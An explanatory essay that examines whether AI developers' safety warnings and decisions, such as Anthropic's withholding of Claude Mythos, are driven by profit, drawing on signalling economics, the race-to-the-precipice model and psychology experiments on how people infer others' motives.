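# Profit-motive explanations of AI companies' conduct and the evidence for them

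## What a profit-motive explanation claims

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier developers talk about the dangers of their products more often than most businesses do. When one of them issues a warning, withholds a model, backs a law or drops a pledge, many observers conclude that it did so for money. A profit-motive explanation is the strict form of that conclusion: the company acted because it expected to gain financially, and would not have acted that way otherwise.

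### One warning and the explanations for it

In April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find security flaws in software far better than human experts can. It said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and set up Project Glasswing, a partnership with technology firms to protect software before any wider release.

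AI executives explain such warnings in a straightforward way: the technology is coming and people should prepare. Their critics give several other accounts, some of which appear in El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026), the Spanish version of a BBC article. Talk of catastrophe, on one account, exaggerates what AI can do and lifts share prices. Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, adds that people who think of AI as almost supernaturally dangerous feel powerless and look to the companies for rescue. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, sees a diversion from environmental damage and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). A column in Singapore, The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday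 hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, ties the warning to the share sale that Anthropic was then preparing. (Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in April. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) covers the listing, in November, so any gain from the warning had to come through customers, private investors or that later sale.)

Anthropic's spokesperson answered the BBC's reporter with blog posts from other organisations that backed the claims about Mythos's abilities. The posts addressed whether the claims were true, but critics had also questioned the motive behind them. A company can issue an accurate warning because it expects the warning to help sales, or a mistaken one in complete sincerity. The Straits Times column cites an earlier case, OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back a model called GPT-2 as too dangerous. OpenAI later released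 it and no disaster followed, which suggests that the fear was excessive. The fear may still have been sincere, and OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models at the time.

### Four forms

"They did it for the money" can mean at least four things, and each would leave different traces.

- The product-first explanation says that a company cut or delayed safety work to ship or sell sooner. Example: a developer halves the testing period for a model because a rival has announced a launch date.
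- The marketing explanation says that a company stresses the dangers of its AI to make the product look powerful to customers and investors. Example: Anthropic publicised Mythos's hacking skill to impress future shareholders.
- The regulatory-capture explanation says that a company warns of danger to obtain rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Example: a large developer asks for a licensing scheme that a start-up could not afford to comply with.
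- Safety-washing means presenting a company as more careful than its conduct warrants, to gain trust. Example: a developer advertises a safety team that has no power to stop a release.

Writers have extended the marketing explanation beyond press releases. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) applies it to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. The article compares the cards to the side-effect warnings in drug advertisements, but notes that companies publish them voluntarily and suggests that the frightening episodes in them are excellent advertising. Its example is a story in OpenAI's card for GPT-4 that left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Readers can check that the card omitted these details, but the purpose of the omission is an inference. In *Dear AI Companies*,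 the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such frightening talk "doom trolling" and says that a company could build and promote useful AI products without it. He may be right that companies have a choice, but that doesn't explain why they choose to talk this way.

The four forms can lead to conflicting predictions. Product-first reasoning predicts that a company with an impressive new model will release it, but Anthropic withheld Mythos. The regulatory-capture explanation holds that a developer that warns of danger wants rules. Some critics in the BBC article think nearly the reverse, that the warnings encourage regulators to stand aside by suggesting that only the companies can hold off bad actors. These two explanations predict opposite behaviour in front of a legislature. Saying only that a company was after profit therefore doesn't specify which of these predictions to test.

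The term "safety-washing" derives from "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet and saved on laundry. "Ethics-washing" applied the idea to technology companies that published ethical principles or hired ethicists mainly to calm critics and head off regulation. "Machinewashing", which came into use around 2018, has a similar meaning. Business-ethics scholars define it as misleading conduct about the ethics of AI systems, through words, images, omissions or symbolic acts, and they include covert lobbying against stricter rules. Safety-washing is narrower because it concerns safety claims, meaning a developer's public statements about the risks of its AI or its own precautions.

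The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, whereas experts still disagree about what would make an advanced AI system safe. An accusation of safety-washing may therefore amount to a disagreement about which safety research matters. The accusation is stronger when the accuser compares a company's conduct with the company's own promises.

### Incentive, motive and selection

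Profit-motive explanations often run together three claims that need separate support. The table applies them to the Mythos warning.

| Claim | What it says about the warning | What would bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money was available | The warning could raise Anthropic's sales or valuation | How customers and investors react to warnings |
| Decision-makers acted for the money | Executives issued the warning because they expected that gain | Internal messages; choices in which caution cost revenue |
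| Competition removes companies that do not | Developers that pass up such gains lose ground to those that take them | What happened to companies that gave up revenue |

The easiest of these claims to show is that a company could make money from what it did. It is also the least informative, because almost everything a large company does affects its income. Showing that money was the motive requires evidence about particular people at a particular time.

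An explanation based on competitive selection doesn't require evidence about anyone's motives. Suppose every executive in the industry wanted to be careful, but careful companies attracted less investment and so trained weaker models. After a few years the leading companies would be the less careful ones, though nobody had decided to put profit first. Some remarks about Anthropic concern this kind of competitive pressure. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale prospectus as saying that its business will lose to rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, and that the company will slow development only if the whole industry does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their models' guardrails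 as less restrictive Chinese models compete with them.

Both remarks describe pressure. It is harder to say whether that pressure has removed any company, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and most are young. A company may also cite competition because it is a respectable excuse. It is also unclear what kind of conduct selection favors. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, the market rewards at least some kinds of caution.

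Rewards can also change behaviour when no firm goes bankrupt and nobody calculates what they will gain. *The psychology of AI doom*, an essay critical of alarm about AI, describes people who began with mild statements about danger, received attention and praise, and grew more alarmist over time without ever deciding to exaggerate. The rewards it lists are visibility, the chance to play saviour, and business for firms that help others comply with new rules. The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Columnists gain readers by debunking hype, and companies that expect regulation to cost them money benefit when the public stops worrying.

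### Why profiting from an act does not show the reason for it

A surgeon who is paid per operation profits from every operation, including the ones that save lives. The fee shows only that the surgeon has an incentive to operate. Evidence that the surgeon operates for the fee would include unnecessary operations, or a change in the number of operations when the fee changed.

The difficulty is worse with AI companies because observers can explain opposite acts by profit. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, critics called it marketing. Had Anthropic released the model to everyone, critics could have called that putting the product first. An explanation that fits either choice gets little support from the one the company made. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the act is if the company wants money than if it wants what it says it wants. Statisticians express this comparison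 as a likelihood ratio.

Mixed motives complicate the matter further, and they are the ordinary case. People take jobs for the salary and because they like the work. The definition of a profit-motive explanation contains a counterfactual, "would not have done it otherwise", and three situations look alike from outside until one asks about it:

- The expected gain was enough by itself and the safety concern was not. The profit-motive explanation is true.
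- Either reason would have been enough by itself. Money was a motive, but the explanation is false, because the company would have acted anyway.
- Neither reason was enough alone and the company needed both. The explanation is true, yet so is its mirror image: without the safety concern, the company would not have acted.

On Amodei's account, most of Anthropic's conduct falls where these cases are hardest to tell apart. If customers prefer safe models, then safety work and the pursuit of revenue lead to the same decisions, and those decisions are weak evidence of motive. He went further on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message reported by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that the company would not bend to business or political pressure and that its stronger finances only strengthened its resolve. More money does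 make it easier to turn down a particular sale, but going public also gives a company new shareholders to disappoint. The shares rose by more than a third that day, so the statement required no sacrifice when he made it.

A company is also many people. The engineers who tested Mythos, the executives who limited access to it and the staff who produced what the Straits Times column calls a slick video may have had different reasons. Marketing could therefore explain the video without explaining the decision to withhold the model.

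### How the companies are set up

A company's legal structure determines who may put something ahead of profit and who can stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. In the Boston 25 News article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, compares this duty with that of Twitter's directors when Elon Musk bought the company. Musk offered so much that they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations and refused, though they have wide discretion over how to measure the public benefit.

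OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it finished a restructuring that turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Investors in the new company can earn unlimited returns. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* gives the Foundation's stake as 26 per cent, and OpenAI put Microsoft's at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. Later fundraising has probably reduced both stakes. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $15 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that investors expect it to list its shares in 2027.

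Control by a non-profit does not remove the financial motive. The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report relayed by Slashdot (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). It owns a large share of OpenAI, so it has more to give away when OpenAI prospers.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it incorporated in 2021. Willison (2026) compared its charters and found that the purpose changed from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, sets out two centres of power:

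- The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company's performance. It holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.
- The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. According to Boston 25 News, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), once most of the founders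 have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

This arrangement weakens one way money could drive decisions, since outside investors cannot outvote the founders. The company warns in its filing that it may take decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes the arrangement less kindly, saying that ordinary shareholders must simply have faith in seven people. Those seven have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, which reduces what they personally stand to gain but does not remove it.

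The other three developers are part of larger businesses, none of which is a public benefit corporation. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. Meta builds its models in-house and also earns most of its money from advertising. xAI, Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares that June. Anyone offering a profit-motive explanation of these developers' conduct has to specify whose profit they mean. A parent company can run an AI laboratory at a loss for years if the models help to sell something else, and a scandal over an AI product can hurt the parent's businesses outside AI.

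### Which evidence can answer which question

Economic theory helps establish when a safety claim is informative, given that the company might gain by making it whether or not it is true. Psychological experiments can test whether people overestimate how much money motivates others, and whether suspecting a speaker's motive changes how much they believe what the speaker said. Surveys measure how many people distrust AI companies but seldom show why. Published commentary shows which of the four forms writers favour and what grounds they offer.

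The companies' own records are more direct evidence of their conduct. Audits test for safety-washing by comparing pledges with later behaviour. Lobbying and spending records show which rules a company sought or opposed, which provides evidence about regulatory capture. Court exhibits can include messages that executives never expected outsiders to read, and the law punishes false statements in a prospectus. Motive is easiest to see in individual decisions where the company had to choose between caution and revenue.

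## What economic theory predicts about safety talk

A developer knows more about its models than the public does, so the public has to decide how much of what the developer says to believe. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, often with the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who does not. They usually assume that speakers tell the truth only when it benefits them. This assumption is harsh but useful, because it lets economists work out how much the public could learn even from a company that cared only about money.

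### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, using the example of Sally, who is applying to the fictional Rayco Corporation. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happier in whichever job suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether she has it or not, and Rayco learns nothing.

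Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A listener can test a safety claim by asking whether the developer would want people to believe it even if it were false. Suppose a developer announces that its model can break into most computer systems. If customers pay more for models that sound dangerous, the developer wants people to believe the announcement whether or not it is true, and they should learn nothing from it. If such announcements drive customers away or bring in regulators, a developer with a harmless model would keep quiet, so the warning is fairly good evidence of danger. The claim "our model is safe" usually fails the test, because almost any seller would like buyers to believe it.

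Most cases lie between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies, and that the listener learns more when the two want similar things.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model's danger is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public sets its precautions to match its best estimate. The developer wants precautions 0.1 higher than the true danger, perhaps because alarm is good for sales. Exact figures would soon lose their meaning, because the public would subtract 0.1 and the developer would add more to compensate. Vague words can still be informative. Suppose "low" means a danger below 0.3 and "high" means anything above. The public responds to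 "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.2 would like precautions of 0.3. It honestly says "low", because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65 is. If the developer wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the true danger, no such pair of words would be credible and the public should ignore what it says.

A company's warning can convey rough information even when the company has a financial interest in alarm, provided that the interest is moderate. A listener might reasonably conclude that the danger is not low, but could infer little from whether the company wrote "severe" or "catastrophic".

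The theory also allows an outcome in which the public ignores all safety claims. Developers then have no reason to make their claims accurate, and the inaccuracy justifies the public in ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin point out that this outcome is always consistent with rational behaviour. They still find it absurd in cases like the happier version of Sally's, because people in practice start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Laboratory experiments suggest that people are more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders' messages carried more information than predicted, and receivers relied on them more. It is uncertain whether this applies to a company with lawyers and a press office.

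Many safety claims aren't pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and claims that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify at the other. Anthropic's statements about Mythos fell at different points on this continuum. Apple and Amazon had access to the model and could check whether it found security flaws, but they had no comparable way to check Anthropic's reasons for holding it back.

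### Costly signals

An action may convey information credibly when talk can't. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how, using another hiring example. Suppose half of all applicants are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

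- A weaker applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying.
- A stronger applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1.

Only the stronger applicants study, so the employer can identify them, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. The arrangement may also be wasteful, because if nobody could study, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5 and both groups would be better off.

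Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality being signaled. A high cost isn't enough, because if education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

By this reasoning, giving up money does not by itself prove that a company is sincere. Suppose a developer turns down a $100 million contract because it considers the intended use dangerous. A careless developer would have lost the same $100 million by refusing. Any difference between them must come from something other than the contract's value, and Spence allows for one by counting psychological costs along with financial ones. Executives who fear the use would find it painful to sign, so they lose less overall by refusing. But $100 million also matters less to a rich company than to one that is short of cash. If a wealthy developer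 refuses and a struggling one accepts, the difference may reflect only their finances.

Some signals become costly only later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways in which governments and companies can attach costs to their statements about AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
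- Sunk costs are expenses that the company accepts from the start, such as building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due over time, for instance through continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front but the company can offset them later. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models.

Safety research and public safety commitments differ as evidence of motive. Research that also improves the product may be profitable, so a developer with no interest in safety might fund it too. A public commitment works only if someone notices when the company breaks it and can penalize the company. Otherwise, even a solemnly worded commitment is cheap talk.

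Developers can't always supply better proof. Miles Brundage explains in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the evidence outsiders would need may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He suggests neutral auditors, who could vouch for a claim without publishing everything behind it, and payments to whistleblowers who expose false claims. Both would make false claims cost developers more than true ones, as Spence's theory requires.

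### Asking for a rule that burdens oneself

A company can also support its warnings by asking legislators to regulate it. This may be a less costly signal than it looks, because a rule could hurt its rivals more than the company itself.

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules. Some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support the same laws because they can sell more when the legal shops are shut. Yandle also gives a much older example, in which London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to have London's dimensions.

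Yandle was explaining why some regulations pass and survive. The Baptists in his story are sincere, and the bootleggers' support does not make drinking less harmful. The regulatory-capture explanation goes further by giving one company both roles. Finding that a safety law has some supporters who profit from it is therefore far from enough to show that a particular supporter's warnings were a pretext. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "crude".

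Unlike bootleggers, who don't have to close on Sundays, a developer that asks for mandatory testing would have to test its own models. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a company gains from a measure that also burdens it. In their model, a rule raises the costs of a dominant firm's small rivals, so they produce less and the dominant firm can charge more. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price at which it can sell its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy requires no period of losses and can be profitable even if every rival stays in business.

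For a small change in costs, one can write their condition as follows:

*w* × (rise in rivals' marginal cost) > rise in the dominant firm's average cost, where *w* = (1 − σ)ε<sub>s</sub> / [(1 − σ)ε<sub>s</sub> + ε]

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and ε<sub>s</sub> is the percentage by which rivals expand their output in response to the same rise. If σ is 0.6, ε is 0.8 and ε<sub>s</sub> is 2 (invented values), *w* is 0.5. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) then lets the dominant firm raise its price by about $5. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $5 per customer to its own costs.

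Many safety duties don't work this way, because writing a safety report or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has. A hypothetical $20 million audit would cost 20 cents per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $20 per customer for one with a million. A fixed cost like this gives a surviving rival no reason to raise its price, but it can drive small companies out or deter new ones from entering. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the theory to such cases, which earlier work had largely neglected.

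Whether regulatory capture explains a company's support for a bill therefore depends heavily on the bill's details. If the bill exempts small developers, it burdens the large company but not the start-ups. If customers can easily switch to foreign models outside the law's reach, the large company can't raise its price much. But Salop and Scheffman note that a rule can raise profits across a whole industry, even when it burdens every member equally, if new competitors find it hard to enter and customers have few alternatives. A company that backs a rule likely to lose it money on all these counts is hard to explain as a bootlegger, unless it was trying to prevent a stricter one.

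### Cutting safety while fearing the result

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) shows that the product-first explanation doesn't require a company that cares more about sales than about safety. In the paper's model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

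Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. So no team gains anything from a disaster, whoever causes it.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

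*s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5. Five teams would choose 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.5, two teams would choose complete safety and five would choose 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost none. AI developers regularly publish test scores for their models, so their situation is probably closer to the one where capabilities are public.

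Enmity in the model could equally represent lost profits or a belief that the rival would misuse the technology. A developer that shortens its testing to beat a competitor may therefore be acting from greed or from fear of what the competitor would do, and the shortened testing looks the same in both cases.

The model assumes one race with one winner, while real developers release many AI models and several of them sell at once. A contributor to *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams need to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. That seems right for failures that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files. The objection is less reassuring about rare disasters that no customer has yet experienced.

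Developers might hope to escape the race by offering to slow down if the others do. This offer isn't self-signalling, because a developer would like its rivals to slow down whether or not it intends to do the same. Farrell and Rabin describe the same weakness when one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output, but they suspect that such offers work more often than strict theory allows. Brundage argues that companies find it easier to be careful when they have good evidence that others are being careful. His argument is compatible with the race model, in which knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger, because the information he wants companies to share is about their precautions.

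### Weighing an act as evidence

Spence describes an employer who revises probabilities as information about applicants comes in. An observer of AI companies can do the same with competing explanations of their conduct, by multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has just warned about its own model. One explanation is that the company gave the warning only because it expected to profit, and takes other precautions only for the same reason, while the other is that it cares enough about safety to accept some losses. An observer starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first explanation, or a probability of 80 per cent. The observer then considers the warning and, separately, the company's decision about a lucrative contract for a use it considers dangerous. In each row of the table, the likelihood ratio is the first probability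 divided by the second.

| What the company does | Probability if it acts only when it pays | Probability if it accepts losses for safety | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 4 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues the warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Refuses the contract | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 1 to 2 |
| Signs the contract | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 6.3 to 1 |

The warning doesn't change the probability of "acted only because it paid", and ten more like it wouldn't either, because both kinds of company would issue them. The refusal cuts that probability from 80 to 33 per cent. Suppose that, of 1,000 companies, 800 act only when it pays and 200 accept losses for safety. Of the 800, 40 would refuse the contract, and of the 200, 80 would, so two-thirds of the companies that refuse care about safety.

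A critic may reply that the refusal was good publicity. That could be true, but the critic then has to change the probabilities. Suppose publicity raises the probability that a company acting only for profit would refuse to 0.4, the same as under the rival explanation. The company must either refuse or sign, so the probability that it signs falls to 0.6. Each act is now equally likely under both explanations, so both likelihood ratios are 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 whatever the company does. The refusal no longer counts against the profit-motive explanation, but the critic can no longer cite a signed contract in its favour. A defender who attributes refusals to principle and signed contracts to the need to fund safety research has the same problem.

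A more moderate critic might say that publicity raises the probability of a refusal from 0.05 to 0.2, which would make the likelihood ratio 0.5 and the odds 2 to 1. The disagreement would then be about how much the publicity was worth compared with the contract, which people can investigate. Repeated refusals need similar care, because multiplying by 0.125 for each one would soon make the company look highly principled, even though a single decision to cultivate a careful image could explain them all.

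Economists can say which observations would help to separate the explanations, but judging how likely each observation is under each explanation requires knowledge of the companies. Reputation makes this especially hard. Spence designed his model for job applicants, who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he says that more prominent participants may invest in one. Frontier developers are few and prominent, and they expect to be selling for years. Refusing a contract today may help a company win larger ones later, so even a company interested only in profit might sometimes refuse one. It would have less reason to do so if later sales could not make up for the loss, or if it expected nobody to find out. Outsiders seldom hear of secret refusals unless someone leaks them or a court makes the documents public.

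## Experiments on how people infer motives

The observer in the last section's worked example started out thinking it four times as likely as not that a company had acted only for money. That number was invented, but psychologists have tested whether people's actual starting assumptions about others' motives are too cynical. They usually are when people judge individuals. Participants expect money to matter more to others than those others say it does, and the finding has held up in repeated experiments. There is less evidence about companies, and much of it concerns how people judge a company whose mixed motives they already know.

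### Blood donation and smoking rules

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) compared what people said about themselves with what they guessed about others. One of their studies asked about giving blood, either unpaid or for $15. Experimental History, a psychology blog, reports the figures:

| | Would give unpaid | Would give for $15 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants, about themselves | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
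| Participants, guessing about their peers | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

Participants expected the payment to recruit an extra 30 of every 100 peers. Their own answers implied an extra ten, an increase that was not statistically significant. They guessed fairly accurately how many peers would donate for payment, but expected only half as many unpaid volunteers as there were.

This mistake matters for profit-motive explanations, which claim that a company would not have acted as it did if the action had not been profitable. Someone who made the same mistake about a company could correctly predict what it does when caution is profitable but be wrong about what it would do when caution is not.

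The original study was small and used only undergraduates. Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, registered their plans in advance and repeated it with 800 participants in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom. Both groups overestimated the influence of payment, with effect sizes of 0.59 and 0.57. These are values of Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. They also repeated a study of how being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy. Participants again overestimated the influence of self-interest, with effect sizes of 0.75 and 0.84. Those who cared more about other people's needs were no more accurate.

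A weakness of the blood-donation study is that participants only said what they would do. Experimental History notes that about 3 per cent of people actually give blood. By that standard, even the guess that 32 per cent of peers would give unpaid was too high. One reader of the blog concluded that people may judge others accurately and themselves too favourably.

Data from real blood drives partly support that reader. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study of nearly 100,000 donors at 72 American Red Cross drives in northern Ohio, half of which offered gift cards. Among people who had given before, an advertised $5 card raised the likelihood of giving by 26 per cent and a $10 card by 52 per cent. Both increases fall between the two implied by the Miller and Ratner study, which were about 16 per cent (from 63 to 73) for participants' answers about themselves and about 94 per cent (from 32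 to 62) for their guesses about peers.

The comparison is rough, because the rewards and the people differed and some Ohio donors had switched from their usual sites. Experimental History also cites a meta-analysis that found no conclusive effect of paying donors, but considers the underlying studies weak. From these numbers, I think people probably overestimate how much money influences others and also underestimate how much it influences themselves. The smoking study is less open to this doubt, since its participants gave opinions rather than promises.

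### Motives at work

Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, tested similar beliefs about jobs. He used the term "extrinsic incentives bias" for people's tendency to think that others care more than they themselves do about rewards such as pay and job security, and less about things like learning. He cites a survey of 486 people preparing for the American law school admission test. While 64 per cent said they were drawn to the law by interest in it, only 12 per cent thought the same of their peers, and most thought their peers were drawn by the money.

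In Heath's first experiment, 74 business students at the University of Chicago ranked eight motives for working. They then predicted how three other groups had ranked them: their classmates, managers at a unit of Citibank, and the unit's customer service staff. Heath promised $10 for sufficiently accurate predictions. Only 22 per cent of the students put an external reward first for themselves, but 54 per cent expected the managers to do so and 85 per cent expected the service staff to. On average, the students predicted that both Citibank groups would rank pay first, but both groups ranked it seventh.

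About half of the students expected to win the $10, but 12 per cent did. If they had assumed that everyone shared their own ranking, 62 per cent would have won.

People could also show this bias out of vanity, if they like to think their own motives are nobler than other people's. Heath asked another 47 students to rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained after he controlled for those ratings. The bias also extended to job security, which is hard to explain as a belief that other people are greedy.

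A third experiment, with 94 students, suggests that people are more prone to the error when they dislike the work in question. Some of the students read a description of a classmate's last job and predicted what would motivate that person. Those who found the job unappealing thought the classmate cared more about external rewards than they did themselves. Those who liked the job saw almost no such difference, although they too overestimated the classmate's interest in those rewards. Heath suggests that people consult their own reaction to the work, so someone who dislikes accounting can more easily imagine an accountant wanting money than enjoying a balance sheet. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks AI safety research is pointless may find it hard to believe that anyone does it for its own sake.

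Heath's last study took place inside the Citibank unit, among 25 managers and 29 service staff who dealt with one another every day. The bias persisted despite this familiarity, even when staff judged a friend on their own team. However, the service staff did not think their managers cared more about external rewards than they did themselves, though they still slightly overestimated how much the managers cared, compared with the managers' own answers. Critics of AI companies are usually judging executives, so the bias may be weaker in their judgments than the figures for service staff suggest.

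Heath acknowledges that his studies do not prove whether the students or Citibank's staff were wrong about the staff's motives, because the staff may have understated how much they cared about pay. He argues, however, that the students' task was to predict what the staff would say, so a shrewd student would have allowed for some self-flattering answers. The studies therefore show that the students predicted the answers poorly, but the answers could still be untrue.

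### Why money comes to mind

Earlier research had found nearly the opposite. In a well-known experiment, observers read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro and concluded that the writer admired him, even when they knew the writer hadn't chosen the topic. Observers tended to explain behaviour by character and to overlook circumstances.

Heath attributes the difference to some circumstances being easier to see than others. An onlooker rarely notices social pressure, but a salary is obvious. The person earning the salary gets used to it and stops thinking about it. If he is right, the bias should be strongest where the money is conspicuous and other motives are hard to observe. Frontier developers seem to fit that description, because newspapers report their valuations and share prices but have no similar figure for an executive's private worry about a model. However, the money may be conspicuous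 because there is a lot of it, and large sums can influence people.

Custom may also encourage people to talk about money. *The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) argues that people in Western cultures believe self-interest is and ought to be a powerful motive, and so act and speak as though they cared more about their material interests than they do. According to *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022), such talk is convincing because a person who admits to a selfish motive has no apparent reason to lie, while one who claims to be selfless might be hiding something. People therefore disguise kindness as self-interest. For example, charities often raise more by offering donors a candle in exchange for money than by simply asking, even though the donors would not have bought the candle in a shop.

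This makes executives' own statements harder to interpret. When Dario Amodei says that businesses want models they can control, he may be giving his reason for working on safety or the reason investors will find easiest to believe. A statement that safety is profitable is therefore weaker evidence of a profit motive than it seems.

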